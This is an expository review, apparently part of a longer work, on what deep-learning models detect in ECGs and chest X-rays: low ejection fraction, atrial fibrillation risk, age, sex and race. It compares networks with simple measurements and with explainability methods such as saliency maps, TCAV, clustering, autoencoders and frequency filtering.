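The ECG looks less valuable in *Multimodal data integration to predict atrial fibrillation*, which followed 8,374 Americans for a median of 15 years. The clinical score had an AUC of 0.660, and adding a genetic score raised it to 0.752. Adding both an ECG network and a set of blood proteins then raised it only to 0.763. The long follow-up may explain some of the disagreement. An ECG reflects the heart's condition when it is recorded, which becomes less informative over 15 years, while genes stay the same.

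### How much simple measurements explain a low ejection fraction

A weak ventricle often produces a wide QRS complex. Scarred or stretched muscle conducts the signal more slowly, and one of the two main branches of the heart's conduction system may fail (bundle branch block). Diseased muscle also recovers abnormally, which can flatten or invert the T wave. In *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested how well such features could replace a neural network. They trained their models on 20,269 ECGs from Stanford and tested them on 11,518 other patients.

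The table's last column gives each model's squared effect size as a share of the network's, the same measure used for the retinal features.

| Information used | AUC | Share of the network's separation |
|---|---|---|
| Full ECG, neural network | 0.94 | 100% |
| 555 automatic measurements, decision trees | 0.92 | 82% |
| 555 automatic measurements, linear model | 0.90 | 68% |
| Five measurements, decision trees | 0.88 | 57% |
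| Five measurements, linear model | 0.86 | 48% |
| Height of the T wave in one lead | 0.77 | 23% |
| Width of the QRS complex in one lead | 0.75 | 19% |

The five measurements are the height of the T wave in a lead called aVR, the width of the QRS complex, its lowest point in a chest lead, the heart rate, and the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. All five make physiological sense. For instance, the heart rate tends to rise to compensate when the heart pumps less blood per beat.

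This result is far better than the one for sex in retinal photographs, where five verified features explained about 4% of the Google network's separation. *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF* supports the same conclusion. Its models used only age, sex and ten ECG measurements, and performed comparably to earlier networks at two hospitals.

The single best measurement comes from a lead that clinicians often ignore. Lead aVR looks at the heart from the right shoulder, so its T wave normally points down. At every moment its voltage is

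aVR = −(I + II)/2,

where I and II are the voltages in two other limb leads. An upright T wave in aVR therefore means that the T waves in leads I and II are, on average, upside down. Doctors already treat inverted T waves in those leads as abnormal, so the measurement is a convenient summary of a known sign.

Doctors cannot read an ejection fraction from an ECG, but they could see much of this signal because many of the ECGs were visibly abnormal. In the Stanford test set, 6.5% of patients had a pacemaker and 4.6% had left bundle branch block, either of which would make a cardiologist suspect heart disease. Testing the network only on ECGs that cardiologists had read as normal would show how much of the signal they miss.

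The network also used information beyond these five measurements, and that information did not always help. In UK Biobank, the network's AUC fell to 0.72, while the five-measurement linear model still reached 0.83 and the T wave in aVR alone reached 0.78. These figures are uncertain because only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction, but a network that relied only on the same measurements should not have done worse than the linear model. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the ECG machines processed the signal differently, which would mean that the network had learned details specific to Stanford's recordings. At Columbia, another American hospital, the network still did better than the linear model, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.80.

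### How much the atria explain atrial fibrillation

The usual explanation for the atrial fibrillation signal is that the atria change before the rhythm does. They enlarge, and scar tissue replaces some of the muscle. The electrical impulse then takes longer to cross them, which should widen the P wave or change its shape. In interatrial block, for example, the impulse passes slowly from the right atrium to the left. Attia and colleagues note that this condition is linked to atrial fibrillation and stroke, but that doctors seldom report it.

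They also propose that part of the atrium may be fibrillating during the recording. In one study they cite, ultrasound showed fibrillation in the left atrial appendage, a small pouch off the left atrium, in nearly a quarter of patients whose ECGs appeared to show sinus rhythm. Such localized fibrillation could produce waves too small for a cardiologist to see but detectable by a network, which would then be detecting atrial fibrillation as it happened.

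Simple ECG measurements have been much less successful at predicting atrial fibrillation than at detecting low ejection fraction. Earlier researchers tried the PR interval and several properties of the P wave, but according to Attia and colleagues, no single one predicted atrial fibrillation well enough to be clinically useful. Hughes and colleagues warn that their findings probably do not extend to atrial fibrillation, where earlier studies suggest that networks do much better than measurements. Neither paper gives an AUC for P-wave measurements combined, so it is unknown how much of the Mayo network's accuracy those measurements explain.

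The best evidence for the enlarged atrium comes from *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, published in 2026. Its network learned from 21,749 heart MRI scans to estimate the size and function of the left atrium from an ECG. In two outside groups, the estimates were strongly associated with new atrial fibrillation, even after adjusting for clinical risk factors. Each standard deviation increase in estimated atrial volume was associated with a 66% higher risk of stroke caused by clots from the heart.

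An ECG therefore contains information about the atrium's structure, and that information predicts the disorder. The estimates were associated with later disease at least as strongly as direct measurements from images, although a network that only estimated the atrium's size, with some error, should do worse than a scan that measures it. So the ECG estimates probably also reflect something else, such as slow conduction or age. Researchers could test how much these other factors contribute to the Mayo network's AUC by comparing patients with the same atrial volume.

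### Why heat maps are not enough

A heat map shows where a feature is on an ECG or a photograph, but not what the feature is. Researchers can check the maps better on an ECG than on a photograph, because they can give the network a task whose answer lies in a known part of the trace.

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, trained networks to measure the height of a particular wave in each lead. If a network is measuring the T wave in lead II, a correct map should highlight that wave in that lead. Plain saliency maps, which show how much the output changes when each reading changes slightly, concentrated on the right part of the heartbeat. Most of the other methods did not, including Grad-CAM, the most popular one for ECGs. Grad-CAM had passed the random-weights test described earlier, so a map can depend on what a network has learned and still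 highlight the wrong part of the heartbeat.

### Concept tests

A concept test checks whether a network uses a feature that doctors already have a name for, such as a wide QRS complex. Wagner and colleagues used a concept test called TCAV.

1. Collect some ECGs that have wide QRS complexes and some that do not.
2. Run them through the trained network and record the values in one of its inner layers.
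3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of values. The direction that points from "narrow" to "wide" is the concept vector, v.
4. Take the ECGs of patients with a certain diagnosis and calculate whether moving each one's inner values slightly along v would raise the score for that diagnosis.

In step 4, if a is the list of inner values and h(a) is the score, the effect of a small move is the dot product of the gradient of h and the concept vector v, ∇h(a) · v. The test result is the share of patients for whom this is positive. If the share is 0.9, a wider QRS complex raises the score in 90% of patients. Researchers repeat the test with random sets of ECGs to see what share arises by chance.

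Using a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, Wagner and colleagues found that networks consistently used cardiologists' rules for all the conditions they tested. Doctors routinely diagnose these conditions from an ECG, so the result shows that the method can recover a known answer. The same test could show whether an atrial fibrillation network responds to wide P waves, but it can only check for features that someone has already thought to name.

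### Clustering a network's internal states

Clustering does not require a list of concepts. In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) sorted the moments of an ECG into 20 groups by the similarity of their values in the last three blocks of a network. Each group has a colour, so the ECG becomes a coloured strip showing which moments the network represents similarly.

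The groups matched the parts of a heartbeat, although nobody had taught the network what those parts were. For example, three groups covered the start, peak and end of the T wave. The team then gave a simple model only the share of each ECG that fell into each group. This model had an AUC of 0.77 for ordinary diagnoses, compared with 0.79 for the network, so the groups preserve most of the information the network used.

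The strips also helped to reveal signs of an old heart attack in an ECG labelled normal. But a doctor still has to work out what a coloured group means. Some groups that correlated with diagnoses fell mostly in the flat stretch between heartbeats. That stretch gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so those groups may partly reflect heart rate.

### Autoencoders and generated ECGs

An autoencoder can show what a feature looks like by drawing it. One network, the encoder, compresses an ECG into a short list of numbers, called factors, and a second, the decoder, redraws the ECG from them. In *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) reduced each of 1.14 million ECGs from 251,473 patients in Utrecht to one typical heartbeat, then trained an autoencoder on these heartbeats without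 any diagnoses.

Their type of autoencoder describes each factor by a mean μ and a spread σ, and training minimises

redrawing error + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

where the sum runs over the factors. The second part is a charge for information. A factor with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every ECG costs nothing but reveals nothing about the patient, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 costs about 2.3. The autoencoder therefore uses a factor only if it improves the drawing enough to justify the cost. A larger β encourages the factors to vary independently. The team provided 32 factors, and the autoencoder used 21.

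To see what a factor does, the researchers set all the factors to zero, which produces an average heartbeat, then varied one from −5 to 5 and redrew the ECG each time. One factor closely tracked heart rate (correlation 0.96). Others changed the PR interval, the T wave or the width of the QRS complex.

The team then trained a decision-tree model to detect an ejection fraction below 35% from the 21 factors. Its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary network given the same typical heartbeat. The most important factors corresponded to inverted T waves, a fast heart rate, a raised ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave), a larger P wave with a longer PR interval, and right and left bundle branch block. Most of these match or are closely related to the Stanford measurements, although this team did not choose any features in advance.

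The raised ST segment is a classic sign of a heart attack in progress. Patients having a heart attack are common in a large hospital but not among healthy people at a screening clinic. Van de Leur and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why the Mayo network did less well in a general population (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021, *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*).

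Varying one factor shows what that factor means, but doctors may want to see how the whole ECG changes with a patient's risk. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) added a second autoencoder, called SCAN, that links the factors to a label. It can predict the label from an ECG or generate a typical ECG for a given label. As the risk of death within five years rose, the generated heartbeats developed wider QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves and fainter P waves, all of which cardiologists already recognise as bad signs.

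These pictures show an average patient. To make a counterfactual image, researchers would start from one person's ECG, change the factors just enough to reverse a particular network's prediction, and redraw the ECG. A cardiologist could then compare the two. For the Mayo atrial fibrillation network, a consistently wider P wave in the altered ECGs would support the theory of slow conduction. The method would work only if the decoder could reproduce the features the network was using.

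Patlatzoglou and colleagues showed that this is a serious limitation by measuring how well different models predicted death within five years, first from the full ECG and then from more explainable versions of it.

| Input and model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full ten-second ECG, ordinary network | 0.87 |
| One typical heartbeat, ordinary network | 0.84 |
| The same heartbeat redrawn by the autoencoder, ordinary network | 0.81 |
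| 80 factors, non-linear network | 0.81 |
| 80 factors, linear model | 0.76 |
| 80 factors, SCAN | 0.72 |

The redrawn heartbeats were almost identical to the originals, with an average error of 0.006 millivolts, yet redrawing them lowered the AUC by 0.03. The ordinary network must therefore have used details too small or too rare for the autoencoder to keep. Some of these details may be signs of disease, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues point out that others may be pacemaker spikes or electrical noise from the patient's muscles.

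The near-tie in Utrecht doesn't rule out these losses. Both models saw only one typical heartbeat, so the comparison left out whatever the full recording would have added. The decision trees could also combine the factors in non-linear ways that are harder to explain. The loss could be greater for atrial fibrillation. Reducing ten seconds to one heartbeat removes occasional early beats from the atria, which are a known warning sign, and an autoencoder that smooths away tiny waves would erase the evidence that part of the atrium is already fibrillating.

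## Age and sex from the ECG

The Mayo Clinic team also trained networks to estimate a patient's age and sex from an ECG. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used one ECG from each of 774,783 adults. They limited it to one per person because an ECG is distinctive enough to identify someone, and a network might otherwise recognise a patient from training. They developed the networks on 499,727 people and tested them on the other 275,056.

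The network identified the sex of 90.4% of the test patients correctly, with an AUC of 0.97. Accuracy rose to 96.8% when the researchers set aside the fifth of the ECGs with the least decisive scores. The average error for age was 6.9 years, with an R² of 0.70, whereas guessing the average age for everyone would have given an error of about 13 years. The ECG is a less precise guide to age than the retina, where the Google network's error was under 3.5 years.

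Doctors can't judge a patient's age or sex well from an ECG by eye. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in aging clock models*, a 2023 review, describes physicians who estimated age from ECGs much less accurately than a network and disagreed widely with one another. According to *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, it is "nearly impossible" for a cardiologist to tell a patient's sex from an ECG.

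Neural networks that predict sex from an ECG remain accurate on data collected elsewhere, so a quirk of one hospital's equipment could not explain their performance. In *Electrocardiographic sex index*, Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025) reported an AUC of 0.947 for a network trained in North Carolina and 0.916 when they tested it on patients in China. A network trained in Boston did better on UK Biobank volunteers (0.971) than on its own hospital's patients (0.943), probably because disease makes an ECG harder to classify.

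### Sex differences cardiologists already knew about

On average, women's ECGs have smaller QRS complexes, lower ST segments and smaller T waves than men's, according to the review *Sex-related differences in cardiovascular physiology and pathology*. Women's QRS complexes are also slightly briefer. Men's larger hearts are a likely reason, since a larger muscle produces a stronger signal and the signal takes longer to cross it.

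The best-known difference is in the QT interval, which includes the time the ventricles take to recover after each beat. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate. One common correction is

QTc = QT / RR^(1/3),

where RR is the time between beats in seconds. For example, a QT interval of 380 milliseconds at 75 beats per minute (RR = 0.8) gives a QTc of 409 milliseconds. From puberty to menopause, women's QTc is 10 to 20 milliseconds longer than men's, as Grouthier, Matamala and colleagues (2025) note in *Transgender-Affirming Hormone Therapies, QT Prolongation, and Cardiac Repolarization*.

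Testosterone is thought to cause much of this difference. Heart muscle cells recover by letting potassium flow out, and an inward flow of calcium delays the recovery. Adel, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence evaluation of electrocardiographic characteristics and interval changes in transgender patients*, explain that testosterone reduces the calcium flow and may increase the potassium flow. Both effects would shorten the QT interval.

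However, none of these differences is large enough to explain the Mayo network's accuracy. Among 3,295 students in *Central adiposity and sex are associated with the integrative architecture*, the sex difference in QTc had an effect size of 0.43, which corresponds to an AUC of only 0.62. Matching the network's AUC of 0.97 would take about 38 independent features of that strength. The sex difference in height had an effect size of 2.16, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.94, so the network separates men from women about as well as height does.

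### How much the known differences explain

Attia and colleagues tested five ordinary measurements in a separate group of 35,000 people. The best was QRS width, with an AUC of 0.68. They did not report an AUC for all five combined, but *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* includes a similar test.

In that study, a network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.96. Its heat maps mainly highlighted the QRS complex, especially the downward slope after its peak. A simple model using the width of the QRS complex and the height and timing of its main waves reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the width alone. Measured by squared effect size, these features account for about 23% of the network's separation of the sexes.

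The heat maps came from a version of Grad-CAM, which Wagner and colleagues found often highlights the wrong part of the heartbeat. A second test supports the maps, though. Removing the P wave from the ECGs barely changed the network's accuracy and removing the T wave changed it little, but removing the QRS complex reduced it drastically. A heartbeat without a QRS complex is unlike anything in the training data, which may exaggerate the drop.

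The ECG figure of 23% is only slightly higher than the figure for the retina. The 42 retinal measurements from Kumejima had an AUC of 0.804, which corresponds to about 21% of the Google network's separation by the same calculation. But the ECG figure is probably too low, because the simple model left out the QT interval and the T wave, which are both known to differ between the sexes. A fairer test would include every standard measurement, as the Stanford team did for low ejection fraction.

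### Puberty and hormone treatment

The ECG signal is better understood than the retinal one mainly because researchers have watched it change with hormones. If hormones cause it, a network should do poorly at identifying the sex of young children. O'Sullivan, Anjewierden and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric sex estimation using AI-enabled ECG analysis*, trained a network on ECGs from a group of 90,133 children and teenagers. The AUC was 0.65 at ages 0 to 7, 0.88 at 8 to 14 and 0.98 at 15 to 18. A separate network trained only on children under 8 did no better, with an AUC of 0.63, so training mostly on older children did not cause the poor result.

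*Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* (2026) found the same pattern in 29,408 normal ECGs, with AUCs ranging from 0.61 in younger children to 0.96 in teenagers and young adults. Newborns were easier to classify than older infants, possibly because baby boys have a brief surge of testosterone. Neither study measured hormones, and children's hearts and bodies also grow during puberty.

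Hormone treatment in adults is a better test because researchers can compare each person with their earlier self. Adel and colleagues applied the Mayo sex network to ECGs from transgender patients before and after treatment. The network estimates the probability that an ECG came from a male. In 46 transgender women, the average fell from 0.88 to 0.59, and in 18 transgender men it rose from 0.24 to 0.45. Chromosomes cannot explain these shifts because they did not change.

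Grouthier and colleagues measured which parts of the ECG change with hormone treatment. QTc lengthened by 20 milliseconds in 15 transgender women and shortened by 17 milliseconds in 18 transgender men, and each change was about the size of the usual difference between the sexes. The T wave became smaller in the women and taller in the men. QRS width did not change in this study or the Mayo one.

These results suggest that the sex signal has at least two parts. The recovery of the heart muscle depends on a person's current hormones, while the width of the QRS complex probably depends more on the size of the heart. Treatment in adulthood may change heart size slowly or not at all, which would explain why the average scores moved only partway. However, treatment also changes the breasts, fat and muscle between the heart and the electrodes, and these studies do not rule out that these changes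 affect the recording itself.

Heart transplants provide separate evidence for the role of hormones. Adel and colleagues cite research showing that when the donor and recipient are of different sexes, the QTc of the transplanted heart shifts towards what is normal for the recipient's sex.

Differences in hormone levels among people of the same sex have a weaker effect. *Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Electrocardiogram in Determining Sex* (2023) compared the network's scores with blood tests from 58,084 men and 11,190 women. Men whose ECGs looked female had a median testosterone level of 303 ng/dL, compared with 381 ng/dL in men whose ECGs looked clearly male. The two groups' levels overlapped heavily, so the ECG is a poor substitute for a blood test. The oestrogen results are unclear because the study's text reports lower levels in women with male-looking ECGs, while its figures show higher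 levels.

### What the ECG age gap measures

Researchers know less about how networks estimate age. The 2023 review describes a study in which most of the features a network learned correlated with standard ECG measurements. These features predicted age better than the standard measurements. In another study, saliency maps highlighted the slower parts of the signal, including the P and T waves.

As with the retina, most of the interest is in the gap between predicted and real age. Attia and colleagues examined the records of 100 patients with ECGs spanning at least 20 years. Patients whose predicted age was more than seven years above or below their real age more often had a history of heart attack, low ejection fraction, coronary disease and high blood pressure. The paper's summary attributes this finding only to patients whose predicted age was too high.

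One patient had several heart attacks, and his predicted age was far above his real age. At 54 he received the heart of a 16-year-old, and his predicted age fell to 50. At 60, after he had lost weight and stopped taking drugs for blood pressure and diabetes, it fell below his real age. The network was clearly not measuring the age of the heart muscle. However, it was trained only on adults, so it probably could not have recognised a 16-year-old's heart, and transplant surgery also changes the ECG.

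The simplest explanation for the gap between predicted and actual age is existing heart disease, diagnosed or not. Heart disease becomes more common with age, so a network trained on hospital patients can reduce its error by treating the traces of an old heart attack as a sign of age. It then overestimates the age of a 50-year-old with those traces. In that case, the gap would predict heart trouble because it partly reflects disease that is already present.

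High blood pressure could act the same way, since it thickens the heart muscle over many years. Body size is another possible cause, because the tissue around the heart affects the voltage at the skin. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* describes a study of 124,415 ECGs in which networks were trained to estimate body mass index as well as age and sex. Researchers could compare people of the same age, height and weight to find out how much body size contributes to the gap.

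Follow-up studies show that the gap is associated with later disease. *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* applied the Mayo network to 7,780 people in the Tromsø Study in Norway and found that the gap improved predictions of new cardiovascular disease. In *Electrocardiographic Aging and Sex Misclassification Derived From Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues linked an older-looking ECG to atrial fibrillation among patients at a Korean hospital.

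The same gap in years can mean different things in different studies. Kim, Kwon and colleagues counted an ECG as "aged" if the gap was at least 10 years, while *Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk Through the Integration of Genetic Information*, a 2026 study, counted any gap above zero as positive. Studies also correct for regression to the mean differently. The Norwegian study subtracted the expected error at each age, while Trofimova and colleagues, in their work on the retina, also divided the remainder by the slope. With a slope of 0.7, a gap of 7 years by the Norwegian method would be 10 years by the other.

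### Women whose ECGs look male

A network that predicts sex also makes mistakes, and these may carry information about health. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the identification of a sex-related cardiovascular risk continuum* (2025), Sau and colleagues trained a network on half of a collection of 1,163,401 ECGs from a Boston hospital. They then calculated a sex discordance score,

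D = |p − s|,

where p is the network's probability that the ECG is male and s is the person's recorded sex, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. If p is 0.7, a woman has a score of 0.7 and a man has a score of 0.3.

Among all the hospital's patients, higher scores were associated with more deaths in both sexes. Contemporary OB/GYN's *AI-enhanced ECG identifies increased heart disease risk in women* (2025) gives hazard ratios for cardiovascular death of 1.25 in women and 1.20 in men, meaning death rates 25% and 20% higher. The score was also associated with deaths from other causes. This may only show that illness distorts the ECG and makes a patient's sex harder to recognise.

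The team therefore looked at outpatients with normal ECGs, and at volunteers in UK Biobank.

| Group | Hazard ratio, women (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston outpatients with normal ECGs | 1.78 (1.18–2.70) | 1.00 (0.63–1.58) |
| UK Biobank volunteers | 1.33 (1.06–1.68) | 0.98 (0.80–1.20) |

These ratios are for cardiovascular death and are adjusted for other risk factors. The score was significantly associated with risk only in women, which does not by itself prove that the sexes differ. The p-value for the difference, calculated from the published intervals, is about 0.07 in Boston, 0.05 in UK Biobank and 0.01 for the two groups combined, so the difference is probably real.

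Women with high scores also had more heart failure and heart attacks later. Their left ventricles were heavier and their heart chambers larger, and they had more muscle and less body fat. *Sex related cardiovascular risk is non-dichotomous*, an earlier conference report by Sau, Sieliwonczyk and colleagues (2024), found that these differences remained after adjustment for age and body size. The ECG features that contributed most to the network's prediction were all familiar: the width and height of the QRS complex, the shape of the T wave, the QT interval and the heart rate.

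Body composition is unlikely to explain the deaths by itself, because more muscle and less fat normally suggest better health. The heavier ventricle is a more plausible cause. High blood pressure and other strains on the heart thicken its muscle, which makes the QRS complex taller and wider, and therefore more typical of a man. This would raise a woman's discordance score and lower a man's, which could explain why the score is associated with risk only in women.

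To test this, researchers could add the mass of the ventricle to the model that predicts death. If the hazard ratio fell to about 1, the score would be an indirect measure of a thickened heart, which doctors can already see on ultrasound. The conference report does not include this test.

Karabayir and colleagues found a different pattern in hospital patients. They ranked ECGs from most female to most male without using each person's recorded sex, and people in the middle had the highest rates of death and heart failure. Men's and women's ranks also moved closer together with age. An ECG in the middle of the ranking may therefore be a sign of age or illness in either sex. Replacing recorded sex with the rank did not improve simple risk models, which had an AUC of 0.67 for death either way, but it did improve some more flexible models.

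A Korean team led by Park found that atrial fibrillation returned more often after catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys the tissue responsible for it, in patients whose ECG a neural network had classified as the opposite sex's. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiographic 'sex discrepancy' as a predictor of atrial fibrillation recurrence*, Pantelidis, Charitakis and Oikonomou (2025) question whether the network was equally accurate for men and women. If it misclassified one sex more often, the size of the effect could partly reflect that imbalance.

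## Filtering, cropping and degrading X-rays to find the race signal

Cardiologists could check the ECG networks against a list of known sex differences, but radiologists had no such list for race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. They filtered, shrank, blurred and covered the images to find out where the information was.

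The paper describes a widespread belief among radiologists that identifying a patient's race from X-rays is almost impossible. Unlike Delavari and colleagues, who tested whether ophthalmologists could identify patients' sex, the team did not test any radiologists.

### What the race label records

The team defined race as a social, political and legal category that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. It does not measure ancestry, and the team noted that people vary more genetically within races than between them. A network that predicts the label is using something that correlates with race in American patients, which could come from their bodies, their living conditions or the way hospitals take the images.

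Race labels are called "self-reported" because hospitals are supposed to ask patients for them. At a teaching hospital in New York State, a clerk asks patients for their details at registration and records the answers, according to *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*. But Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite research in which clerks chose the label themselves, often from a patient's surname or appearance. They also cite a survey at two New York City clinics, where 33% and 22% of patients described themselves differently from their records.

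The errors are more common for some groups than others. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* describes a comparison in which two sources of data on American veterans agreed on race for over 90% of Black and White patients, 65% to 85% of Asian, Hispanic and Pacific Islander patients, and 23% of Native Americans. Gichoya and colleagues avoided some of this problem by leaving out Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded inconsistently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans. Race was unknown for another 7.5% to 28.2% of patients in the three main datasets.

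Errors in race labels limit the AUC a network can reach. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which health records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of everyone else. If 20% of patients are Black, then at those error rates about 94% of the patients recorded as Black would identify as Black, and so would about 7% of the rest. A network that correctly predicted how every patient identifies would therefore have an AUC of (1 + 0.94 − 0.07)/2, or about 0.93, when tested against the records.

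A real network reached 0.98 in a group with that share of Black patients, so its labels were probably more accurate than this. Many of the errors in the other study were blanks, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, the errors may have been predictable from the images. If a clerk judged a patient's race by appearance, a network might pick up some of the same physical traits.

### Accuracy across hospitals

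The team used chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from three sources: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and Emory University's collection in Atlanta. Each network classified patients as Asian, Black or White, and each AUC measures how well it distinguished one group from the other two. The table gives the results for Black patients.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
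|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| CheXpert | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Emory | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Few of the hidden signals in this field hold up as well in external validation. AUCs across the three groups ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the lowest was for Asian patients at Emory, who made up less than 4% of the patients there. An AUC of 0.98 corresponds to an effect size of d = 2.9, slightly more than the Google network achieved for sex.

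Networks could also tell Black from White patients in other kinds of image. The AUC for chest CT scans was 0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 at two other hospitals. It was 0.81 for mammograms and about 0.92 for neck X-rays. The paper gives both 0.87 and 0.91 for hand X-rays.

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.66 for race, but it used just 1,296 chest X-rays and its confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79. It also retrained only the last layers of a network first trained on other hospitals' images, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may have lowered its performance.

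A quirk of one hospital cannot explain these results, because networks trained on images from a single machine or a single site also performed well. But all the hospitals were American, so a shared practice could still contribute. The paper notes that everyone in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race", but the team did not verify this independence.

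### Known facts about the patients

The team next tested whether the networks were inferring race from other patient characteristics that correlate with it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and lists of each patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61. For mammograms, breast density and age together gave 0.61. A model for Emory patients that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with 0.99 for the network. Measured by squared effect size, these characteristics account for about 3% of the network's separation of Black patients from the others.

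The networks also did nearly as well within groups of similar body mass index (AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99) and among X-rays with no recorded abnormality (0.91 to 0.95). The team reasoned that if the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of worse living conditions, they should do better on older patients, but the networks did about equally well at all ages.

The exception to this pattern was a network trained on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases. Its AUC was only 0.75, a drop the main text does not discuss. Disease is unlikely to explain all of it, because a network trained only on X-rays without abnormalities reached 0.94. Balancing the diseases usually means discarding many images, so the network may have had too few examples.

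The paper's summary states that the networks' performance "is not due to proxies", but its discussion allows that a combination of these proxies and other features could be partly responsible. The evidence supports the more cautious claim, because the proxies were measured crudely. A diagnosis was recorded only as present or absent, and body mass index does not show where a person carries weight. A network can measure disease and the distribution of weight from an X-ray in much finer detail.

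Co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi recalled in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that the team "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy".

### How frequency filtering works

Frequency filtering separates an image's broad shapes from its fine texture. This works because any image is a sum of waves of brightness. For example, a row of four pixels with values 5, 3, 5 and 3 is a flat 4 plus a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. Removing the wave leaves 4, 4, 4, 4, and removing the flat part leaves 1, −1, 1, −1.

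1. Apply a Fourier transform, which calculates how much of each wave the image contains. If f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y of an image N pixels wide and high, then

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N).

F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave that repeats u times across the image and v times down it, and its angle gives the position of the wave's peaks.

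2. Arrange these numbers on a grid with the broadest waves at the centre and the finest ones towards the edge. The number at the exact centre, F(0, 0), represents the overall brightness.

3. Draw a circle of diameter d around the centre. A low-pass filter sets everything outside the circle to zero, which keeps the broad shapes. A high-pass filter sets everything inside it to zero, which keeps the fine texture.

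4. Apply the inverse transform, which adds the remaining waves together to make a new image:

f′(x, y) = (1/N²) Σᵤ Σᵥ F′(u, v) e^(2πi(ux + vy)/N),

where F′ is the grid after filtering.

5. Train a new network on the filtered images and test it on other filtered images.

The X-rays in this experiment were 224 pixels wide. The low-pass filter of diameter 10 has a radius of 5, so it keeps only patterns that repeat up to five times across the image. A high-pass filter of diameter 100 removes patterns that repeat 50 times or fewer, leaving detail less than about 4.5 pixels wide. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, gives these numbers as radii in a caption. If they are radii, both counts double.

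### Race in every band of frequencies

With low-pass filters, the AUC stayed high until the diameter shrank to about 10, when the pictures were extremely blurred. With high-pass filters, it stayed high up to a diameter of about 100, when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. A high-pass filter also removes the overall brightness, so the networks could identify race without it.

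Banerjee and colleagues also report AUCs for telling White patients from the others after the team kept only one band of frequencies, or removed only that band.

| Band (diameters) | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

A model could predict race fairly well from almost any single band of spatial frequencies, and could still predict it when any one band was missing. When the team removed all frequencies between 10 and 150, the AUC was still 0.82.

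It would be easy to conclude that an X-ray contains many different signs of race, some coarse and some fine. But a single structure can appear in every band. A sharp edge, such as the border of a rib, is a sum of waves of all frequencies. For instance, a pattern of sharp black and white stripes is

sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + …,

apart from a constant. The finer waves are weaker, but they all line up at the same edges. A network that sees only the finest ones could still find each edge and measure the distance between them. A radiologist sees an almost uniform grey because the remaining contrast is so faint.

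### Shrinking, cropping and covering the X-rays

The next table lists the study's other tests on MIMIC-CXR. Some of the detailed figures come from the paper's 2021 version. On unaltered X-rays, the networks had AUCs of about 0.93 to 0.98, depending on their design.

| Change to the X-rays | New network trained? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels | yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | yes | 0.78–0.79 |
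| Shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Bright pixels capped at 60% | yes | 0.96 |
| One ninth of the image removed | yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | yes | 0.60–0.88 |
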